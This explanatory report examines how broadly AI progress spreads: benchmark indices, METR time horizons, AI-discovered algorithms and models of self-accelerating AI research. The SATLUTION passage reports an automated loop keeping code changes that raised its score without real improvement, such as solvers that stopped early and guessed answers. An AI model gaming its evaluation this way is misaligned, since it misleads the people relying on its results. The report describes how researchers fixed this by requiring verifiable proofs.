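A new language model usually beats its predecessor at coding, mathematics and translation, because one training run covers all three. The uneven progress of older software might therefore be a poor guide to AI, depending on whether one model's abilities improve together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" for correlations between abilities, such as the tendency of people with large vocabularies to do well on puzzles, rather than for the number of abilities someone has. A model could therefore do many jobs and still improve at each one separately.

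### Putting benchmarks on one scale

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who also used it to estimate training efficiency. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a simple curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Few models have taken every test, so the method links models through the tests they share. In this invented example, a is 1:

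1. An old model scores 73 percent on an easy test and 27 percent on a medium one. By the formula, it is one unit above the easy test and one unit below the medium test, so the tests are two units apart.
2. A new model scores 73 percent on the medium test. It is one unit above that test, and therefore two units above the old model. It scores 50 percent on a hard test, so that test's difficulty equals the new model's capability.
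3. The formula can now predict scores that nobody has measured. The new model should get 95 percent on the easy test, and the old model should get 12 percent on the hard one.

Ho and colleagues found that one number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. It would predict them badly if models had many unrelated abilities. Their formula explained an average of 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. These figures are somewhat inflated because the method used the same scores to build its scale. The formula also missed some differences between model families. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

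Epoch AI scales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. The best models scored 169 in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and in November Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Equal steps on this scale needn't be equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as going from 115 to 130, because the spacing comes from the statistical model.

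### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI also checked how similarly benchmarks rank models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a different kind of benchmark almost as well as on another of the same kind.

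Some of this agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models released years apart. Among children aged four to fourteen, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations, and that benchmarks covering only recent models might disagree more. For the breadth of takeoff, though, the change over time is what matters, and newer models are better at nearly everything researchers test, whatever the reason.

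Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains as much as possible of the variation between models. That sum explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it looks like a measure of general capability. Many models had missing scores, which the analysis filled in from the five most similar models. That probably made the scores look more alike than they are.

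Only one other component stood out from what random data would produce, and only barely. Models score high on it if they are good at doing office tasks on a computer but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, so the component is called "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

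The early success of language models seemed to reflect a deep general ability, because training on fairly unselected web text let them beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Claudiness is slight evidence against this. Anthropic had concentrated on coding with agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks), and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The two worlds have different implications for takeoff. Suppose AI researchers make a model much better at programming. In the deep world, the model also gets better at legal work, but in the contingent world that happens only if someone collects legal data and trains the model on it. AI systems might do that work too, but it would still take time and computing power in each field.

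### Time horizons

An index score doesn't reveal which jobs a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares models with people instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

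1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. A model attempts the same tasks, usually six times each.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50 percent.

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and a model with a two-hour horizon can't always do what a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its ability was therefore uneven even among tasks of similar length, most of which were in software engineering, machine learning and computer security.

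METR later compared time horizons in other domains and found similar exponential growth, but from different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI gives an older example of this spread. On the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, people took a median of 112 seconds and succeeded about 73 percent of the time, while the best AI systems at the time succeeded a little over 40 percent of the time. The same generation of systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

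In November 2026 METR added longer tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, so the 27-hour figure is less certain than the earlier ones.

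The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for errors in the human completion times. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10 percent. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

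Even when AI time horizons double at a steady rate, some doublings can be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily more difficult outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If other domains have a similar range where difficulty hardly rises, a domain where models manage only three-minute tasks could catch up very quickly at first and then slow down.

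### Work that a computer can't mark

The usual explanation for AI's strength in software is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can quickly check a model's attempts, as Chan and colleagues noted for mathematics and coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) contrasts such tasks with choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

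If the explanation is right, models should be weakest where work calls for judgement, and most of the evidence fits. METR asked models to design tests of AI for its own researchers to use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on.

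Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much background as a new employee would get. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results.

Checkable answers can't be the whole explanation, because models also struggle with some tasks that a computer can mark easily. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had answered wrongly. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text, presumably because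 a model can't reason its way to a detail it has misread. Questions about pictures can have definite, checkable answers, so something else must be limiting models' performance on vision.

Games also have clear results. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20 percent of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85 percent.

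### Whether the training carries over

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks might also improve judgement, for example by teaching a model to notice its own mistakes. Results on METR's test-design task offer some support for this. A year earlier, METR had rated every model's designs "clearly below the bar", but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". That is a clear improvement, though METR still had no use for the designs.

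The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives stronger evidence of progress on work that people have to judge. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, compared with about 21 percent each for Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

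Neither result shows what caused the improvement, because newer models also differ in size and data, and developers may have trained them directly on similar work. To isolate the effect of extra training on checkable tasks, a developer could give it to only one of two copies of a model and compare both on work that needs human judges. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark for some unusual skill and checking whether scores on it still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers put into the training data, so they can't be sure that a skill is unusual for the model.

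Data from inside AI companies suggest that gains on benchmarks carry over less well to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that its models do worse on the tasks its employees actually give them than on METR's original tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam compares horizons at an 80 percent success rate, meaning the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. On real work, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. Naam calculates that estimates based on the Epoch index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

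METR's comparison of domains would lead one to expect a difference in level. But Naam also finds that from June to October, OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, messy work will fall further behind. However, four months is a short period, and employees may have given the models harder jobs as they improved, which would hold the measured horizon down. Naam's benchmark figures are also converted from index scores. Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts horizons fairly well, but their formula gives about three hours for GPT-5, already a third more than METR measured.

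### Gaps that close late and gaps that never close

How much these gaps matter for takeoff depends on whether a model's horizon grows as fast in lagging fields as in software. Suppose its horizon is 27 hours in software and doubles every 3.6 months, while in another field its horizon is one sixteenth as long, or about 1.7 hours.

| Growth in the lagging field | Time until it reaches 27 hours | Software's lead by then |
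|---|---|---|
| As fast as software | 14 months | 16-fold |
| Half as fast | 29 months | 256-fold |
| None | Never | Keeps growing |

In the first row, the ratio between the two fields never changes, and the lagging field stays only 14 months behind. This delay matters more for breadth than the ratio does, because once models can handle the longest tasks in a job, their ability to handle even longer software tasks makes little difference to that job. A thousandfold gap, which is within the range METR expects across the economy, would mean a delay of three years if the lagging field grew at the same rate as the leading one, and six years if it grew at half that rate.

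A software intelligence explosion could shorten these delays, but only if the lagging field sped up too. If horizons doubled every month in both fields, a thousandfold gap would mean a delay of ten months. In Epoch AI's deep world, the lagging field would speed up automatically. In the contingent world, it could fall years behind simply because nobody had paid for its training data. Such a gap could look permanent and then close soon after someone paid for the data.

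Gaps can also look permanent because early progress may barely change a test score. If scores on the Remote Labor Index follow the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assume, the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent was a step of about 3.3 units along that curve. An earlier step of the same size would have raised the score from 0.1 to 2.5 percent, which would have looked like almost no progress. Another step of that size would raise it to about 95 percent, but the score could level off before then if the remaining projects depend on an ability that is hardly improving.

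The gaps researchers have tracked so far look more like delays. Models have improved at freelance projects and at designing tests, though from a low level. The evidence is much weaker for work that is hard to score. In an interview that Faisal quotes, METR's Matt Putz called such work "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Grace's warning about measurement applies here too, since fields with good tests probably improve fastest.

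If the gaps close late, takeoff would eventually be broad, and people in lagging fields would have extra months or years to prepare. If some gaps never close, AI could far surpass people at programming and mathematics while still needing them for other work.

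## Algorithms discovered by AI systems

A computer can score attempts to write faster programs by checking the programs' answers and timing their runs. Since 2025, researchers have used language models to improve SAT solvers, data-center software and the code that trains language models.

Most of these systems follow the same procedure. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the version built by Google DeepMind:

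1. A person supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and a second program that scores any candidate.
2. A language model receives several earlier candidates with their scores and proposes changes to the code.
3. The system runs the changed program and scores it. Easy tests come first, so bad candidates fail cheaply.
4. The result goes into a database. A selection of good and varied programs from the database seeds the next round.

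The model can be wrong most of the time as long as its mistakes show up in the score. When Novikov and colleagues switched off selection and gave the model the same starting program every time, the results got much worse. They also got worse when a single small language model wrote all the code.

### Why the score must be fast and reliable

AlphaEvolve may need thousands of proposals, so it becomes impractical when each one is slow to score. SATLUTION, a system that rewrites SAT solvers, went through 70 rounds. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) reports that scoring took about an hour per round on 800 machines, or roughly three days in total. If scoring each round had required a three-month training run, the 70 rounds would have taken more than 17 years.

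An unreliable score is also dangerous, because the loop will keep changes that raise the score without improving the algorithm. Yu and colleagues first tried 20 rounds without fixed rules about correctness. Seven rounds failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some changes made a solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable. They then required a checkable solution or proof for every answer. They also withheld the official competition score until after round 33, so that the system would improve the solver in general rather than tailor it to the scoring formula.

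Even an automatic score can take people a long time to design. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve worked for many months to find the constraints and scores that steered it towards valid solutions. The procedure doesn't work when testing an idea requires a manual experiment, and Novikov and colleagues count such tasks as out of scope.

### What AlphaEvolve improved

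AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications of single numbers and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 49. The new method was the first improvement of this kind in 56 years. AlphaEvolve improved a search program, which then found the method.

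A program can use the same trick on large matrices by treating them as 4-by-4 grids of blocks, splitting each block again, and so on. A matrix with about a million rows allows ten rounds of splitting, so the new method would need about 81 percent as many multiplications as Strassen's, since (48/49)^10 ≈ 0.81. Real programs would gain less, since they stop splitting early to avoid extra additions and data movement. The theoretical gain is also modest, because the new method only lowers the exponent of this approach from 2.81 to 2.79, and theorists already had methods with an exponent of 2.37.

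The results that Google put to use were less elegant. Its data centers waste capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has idle processors, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve found a formula, a few lines long, for deciding which machine should get each job, scoring candidates with a simulator of past workloads. The formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, and had been running for over a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

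AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model family that powers it. Training involves huge matrix multiplications, which the software cuts into pieces that fit the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the size of the pieces, which made that part of the software 23 percent faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. That part must therefore have taken up only about 5 percent of the training time, which limited the possible saving. The work took days instead of months of engineering, which may matter more for later research than the 1 percent saving.

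A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported larger gains at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, roughly quadrupled the speed of its models of the forces between atoms. Google chose these successes for an announcement of a product it sells and did not report how many attempts failed. Klarna may also have started with less polished code than Google's, which would leave more room for improvement.

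Similar systems are now available outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The Japanese company Sakana AI applied its system, ShinkaEvolve, to its team's entry in a programming contest, which used a SAT solver. ShinkaEvolve made the entry up to ten times faster by changing how the problem was translated into a formula for the solver.

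### New algorithms or better code

A program can become faster because it uses a new algorithm or because someone wrote the old one more efficiently. *AlgoTune* (Press, Amos and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of about 150 numerical tasks that tests language models against programs that use standard scientific libraries. The models made the programs about 1.7 times as fast on average, but only through surface-level changes to the code, and they found no new algorithms.

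SAT solvers are a harder test because experts have refined them for decades. An early system, AutoSAT by Sun and colleagues, let a language model rewrite some of a solver's rules of thumb. It beat the old solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 datasets but the much stronger Kissat on only 4.

SATLUTION modified entire SAT solvers. It started with five programs from the 2024 SAT Competition and used one Claude model to plan changes and another to write them. Each new version was scored on the 400 instances from that year's competition. Yu and colleagues then tested the results on the 2025 instances, which had not been used during development. The best version solved 347, 4 percent more than the 334 solved by the 2025 winner on the same machines. The new versions combined known techniques, such as symmetry breaking, with new rules for switching between strategies. The changes were so entangled that the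 researchers could not say how much each contributed.

Yu and colleagues are not quite right to present this as a victory over human-designed solvers, because the developers of the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, had also used language models to improve it (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*).

Green and colleagues had an AI agent write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas, rather than one better solver for all of them. For each family, the agent saw 80 percent of the instances and had two hours to work. The researchers tested its solver on the remaining instances against whichever of four recent competition winners did best on that family. Each solver cost $37 on average.

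| Result across 189 families | Without checking answers | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement (geometric mean) | 12-fold | 5-fold |
| Families improved at least 100-fold | 27% | 14% |
| Families where the new solver was better | 64% | 64% |

If a separate, verified program checks each answer, nobody has to trust the code that an AI system wrote. But the time spent checking can erase the gain. On one family of problems, the new solver did 917 times better than the general solver before counting the time to check its proofs, and almost four times worse after.

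On another family of instances, the improvement was about 323,000-fold. The comparison counted each failure as 1,200 seconds, so the general solver must have failed on most of these instances, while the new one needed about four milliseconds each. Such gains are possible because a specialised solver can identify the problem a formula encodes. One of them detects formulas that describe rooks on a chessboard and works out that there are more rooks than the rows can hold, whereas a general solver works only with the clauses and may search for hours.

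Green and colleagues conclude that the specialists used known methods from a vast literature rather than new algorithms. This agrees with the AlgoTune result, but the gains were much larger. Knowing which existing method suits a problem can produce far larger gains than refining the code.

Most of the specialists reject formulas from other families. Their advantage also shrank in real software. Green and colleagues put specialists into five systems, but the specialists beat the existing tools on new inputs in only two, both of which check chip designs. The other systems use solvers in ways that the specialists don't support, or have faster methods of their own.

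Green and colleagues report that a general solver built from over a hundred early specialists won "the SAT track" of the 2026 SAT Competition. SAtRes reported that Satsuma and Kissat won the main track as a whole, so "the SAT track" must refer to something else, possibly the ranking for satisfiable formulas or one of the AI categories. Under the rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers compete in separate categories and can't win the regular prizes.

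AI agents can also write a competitive solver from scratch in a field with fewer competing solvers. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes a solver for formulas that mix logic with linear arithmetic. An agent wrote it in about a month, and it solved more instances than the 2026 competition winner in that category. The model's training data may have included the code of existing solvers, so this result is also better evidence of skill with known methods than of invention.

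### A faster 3-SAT algorithm that nobody can use

In autumn 2026, AI systems found new algorithms for problems that had stumped theorists for decades. The first was 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three alternatives. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which any algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a constant above zero. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that breaks this limit.

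For a formula with m clauses, Anthropic's algorithm takes 2^(C × m/√log m) steps, where C is a constant. The exponent therefore grows slightly more slowly than the number of clauses. This advantage builds up extremely slowly, because the exponent per clause halves only when m is raised to the fourth power. Going from a thousand clauses to a trillion halves it once, and halving it again would take 10^48 clauses.

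*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates the crossover point, the formula size above which the algorithm is faster than the best earlier ones. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, this was 2^33858 clauses. Majdoddin then used Claude models to improve the algorithm, which lowered the crossover to about 2^420 (10^126) clauses. For comparison, the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. The crossover for 3-SAT in general is far higher, and Majdoddin proved that no method built in the same way could be faster than the earlier ones below about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm has an even later crossover. Both companies' papers state that their algorithms are not meant to be run, so no SAT solver became faster.

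The change in theory is much larger. Researchers had used the hypothesis to prove that many other problems are hard, and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds, if not thousands, of results are affected. They propose to rebuild on an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out only algorithms whose running time has an exponent of n raised to a power below 1, such as 2^(n^0.9). The new algorithms are slower than that, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out, so the weaker assumption may still be true. Brunner and colleagues show that the usual way of proving problems hard still works under this assumption, though it gives slightly weaker limits.

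The breakthrough applies to some other problems, but not all. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), it also gives faster algorithms for vertex cover, such as finding the fewest junctions where cameras could watch every road. If the chosen junctions must also form a connected network, the result is not known to help. The natural way to write that condition as a formula takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n cancels the savings.

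### Matrix multiplication and spanning trees

OpenAI also found a faster method for multiplying large matrices. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) gives the previous best exponent as 2.371339, and the new one is 9/4, or 2.25. The table shows the effect on multiplying two matrices with a million rows and columns each.

| Method | Exponent | Steps, with constants left out |
|---|---|---|
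| Schoolbook | 3 | 10^18 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7 × 10^16 |
| Best before October 2026 | 2.371 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10^13 |

The new method takes about a fifth as many steps as the previous record, but nobody runs either one. Practical programs use the schoolbook method or sometimes a few rounds of Strassen's. OpenAI's original proof did not spell out an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplied an explicit one, which cuts the matrices into blocks as Strassen's does. With 4-by-4 blocks, an exponent of 2.25 would require about 23 multiplications instead of AlphaEvolve's 48, so the new method presumably needs much larger blocks and has large constant factors.

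*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that the result holds for every number system in which division works. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI proved later that month that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. OpenAI also formalized the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Many researchers had expected the best exponent to be 2, which would have allowed another 32-fold saving at a million rows. Matrix multiplication therefore joins the textbook problems whose growth rate cannot be improved, and future gains can come only from constant factors, special kinds of matrices or better use of hardware.

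The third result concerns minimum spanning trees, such as the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm whose number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of possible cables. They credited its main ideas to an OpenAI model, according to a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cites earlier algorithms that came very close. One was just as fast but relied on random choices. Another, which Bernard Chazelle published in 2000, made no random choices but took longer by a factor that grows extremely slowly and stays at 4 or below for any network a computer could store.

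The new algorithm settles whether randomness or that last factor is necessary. Ignoring constant factors, it could be at most about four times faster on any real network. No mapping or network-planning program seems to have become faster because of it.

### Whether AI spreads the gains more evenly

Nobody has given the same set of problems to human programmers and AI systems and compared how widely their speedups vary. The tests on SAT families come closest to showing what happens when effort is equal. Each family was tested with the same agent, time limit and kind of score, yet the results ranged from enormous gains to losses. Green and colleagues found that the family affected the results far more than the amount of work the agent did. Scoring took little compute, so the agent could search for improvements in every family, but the structure of the formulas seems to have determined how much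 there was to find.

AI could still remove one cause of uneven progress, the shortage of interested researchers. A company with an obscure scheduling problem could not have hired a team to write its own solver, but it may well spend $37 to have AI write one. AlphaEvolve's record in mathematics also suggests that AI can work on a wide range of problems. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open problems and usually needed only hours to set one up. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent, and some of the ties may be on problems where no better answer exists.

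All of those problems could be scored automatically, though. The practical gains so far are mostly in programs that a computer can time and check, and cheap AI labour will probably widen the gap between such programs and everything else. The effect on how widely progress spreads is mixed, because more domains can get their own improvements, but an improvement such as the rook solver is useless outside its domain.

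The theoretical results suggest that stronger models may need less guidance from a score. The loop can build on a program that runs 2 percent faster, but a proof checker gives no partial credit for half a proof, and AI systems found these proofs anyway. AI systems could therefore become able to solve other problems that have no useful partial score. People or computers could still check the finished proofs, though. A plan for running a hospital or a research group can't be checked this way, and someone may have to follow it for years to learn whether it works.

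## Returns to research effort and whether self-improvement would accelerate

If AI systems do software research, every improvement gives them more capacity to look for the next one, but the next one is usually harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy model to show how these two effects compete. In the model, hardware is fixed and one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

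| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes two months. If it takes three times as many, progress slows down. If it takes only one and a half times as many, progress speeds up and efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so the model must stop matching reality before then.

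### The growth law

The economist Charles Jones introduced a more general version of this contest in 1995 to describe productivity. Erdil and colleagues apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is software efficiency, I is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up as research effort increases. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

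The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. If effort keeps growing at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. When r is 2, each doubling of effort eventually brings two doublings of efficiency.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays the same:

1. The amount of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency, so A can take the place of I in the law.
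2. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β).
3. When A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β).
4. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last one.

Each doubling takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. In the toy model, λ is 1, and r is 0.63 in the case that slows down and 1.7 in the case that speeds up. The derivation leaves out any research tasks that AI can't do and any need for more computing power.

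### Stockfish, the best-measured case

Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to their efficiency series for Stockfish, measuring effort by the number of tests developers ran each day. They added random variation to the law and allowed for sudden jumps, because the switch to a neural network in 2020 would otherwise have distorted the fit. They repeated the fit 100 times to see how much chance could have affected the result.

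The best estimates for Stockfish are 0.476 for β and 0.392 for λ, which give an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. If AI software behaved like Stockfish, each doubling would take about 6 percent longer than the last. But the estimate of r is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so the data don't rule out acceleration.

Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55 percent a year by the 23 percent growth in tests, a common shortcut, gives a very different r of 2.4. This shortcut is reliable only if growing effort has driven progress for long enough that both series grow steadily. If developers had run the same number of tests every day for ten years, Stockfish would still have improved, and dividing by zero growth would have made r infinite.

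The evidence that effort affected Stockfish's progress is statistically significant but not strong. A model that included effort predicted the last fifth of the data only slightly better than one that didn't. Progress may also have driven effort, if volunteers ran more tests when the project was going well. Even so, the evidence for chess is better than most. When Erdil and colleagues tried the same approach on 67 years of data for the US economy, they could not establish that the number of researchers affected productivity. The two had risen almost in lockstep, which makes their effects very hard to separate.

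The Stockfish estimate of r also depends on the formula that converts rating points into speedups, because r is proportional to the logarithm of the speedup. In the test where one side had eight times as much time, the formula gave a speedup of only 4.6, and the logarithm of the true factor was 1.36 times as large. If the formula understated every gain in that proportion, r would be about 1.1 and progress would accelerate. With the constant that fits ten-second games, r would fall to about 0.56. So even in the domain with the best data, r could be above or below the threshold for acceleration.

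### Four domains with one efficiency figure each

For computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT and linear programming, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over the whole period. They measured effort by using OpenAlex, a database of research papers, to count the authors who had published on each subject.

A single rate of progress isn't enough to determine both β and λ, so the researchers started with a very wide range of possible values, in which r had a 90 percent chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and gave more weight to values that fitted the observed progress. The interval for Stockfish in the table is approximate and was calculated from its standard error.

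| Domain | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r by simple division | Best or median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning (samples) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
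| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 19 months | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |

The table applies each domain's estimates of β and λ to AI research on fixed hardware, to show how progress would unfold if AI research followed the same pattern. The last column gives the time for ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

| Domain | β | λ | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings |
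|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 0.65 | 2.14 | 65% shorter | 1.5 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.02 | 1.48 | 27% shorter | 3.5 months |
| Computer vision | 0.99 | 1.41 | 25% shorter | 3.7 months |
| Linear programming | 1.29 | 1.26 | 2% longer | 11 months |
| Stockfish | 0.48 | 0.39 | 6% longer | 13 months |

Progress can still be fast while it is slowing down. With Stockfish's values and a fast initial rate of progress, software would become a thousand times more efficient in little more than a year.

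The linear programming row seems to contradict the previous table, because its doublings get longer even though its median r is above 1, which means acceleration. This can happen because the median λ and the median β are calculated separately and may not come from the same pair. Suppose three pairs of λ and β are equally likely: 1 and 0.9, 2 and 1.8, and 1.1 and 4. The medians are 1.1 for λ and 1.8 for β, which suggests a slowdown, yet λ is larger than β in two of the three pairs. The doubling times for all the domains except Stockfish are therefore only illustrations.

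### Is the spread between domains real?

The very high r for SAT rests on the weakest figure. Erdil and colleagues derived that figure from a statement by Fichte and colleagues that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and they assumed that hardware speed had doubled every two years. But Fichte and colleagues based their statement on counts of solved instances, not on speedups.

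Grace measured actual running times and found a 1.5-fold speedup every two years, or a doubling every 3.4 years. The figures in the table imply that the number of SAT authors doubled about every eight years. Dividing that by Grace's doubling time would give an r of 2.4 instead of 4.2. Using the 5 to 15 percent a year in her summary would give 0.6 to 1.7. Her data cover only a few years of the period, so these are rough checks, but they show that the choice of measurement can move SAT across the threshold.

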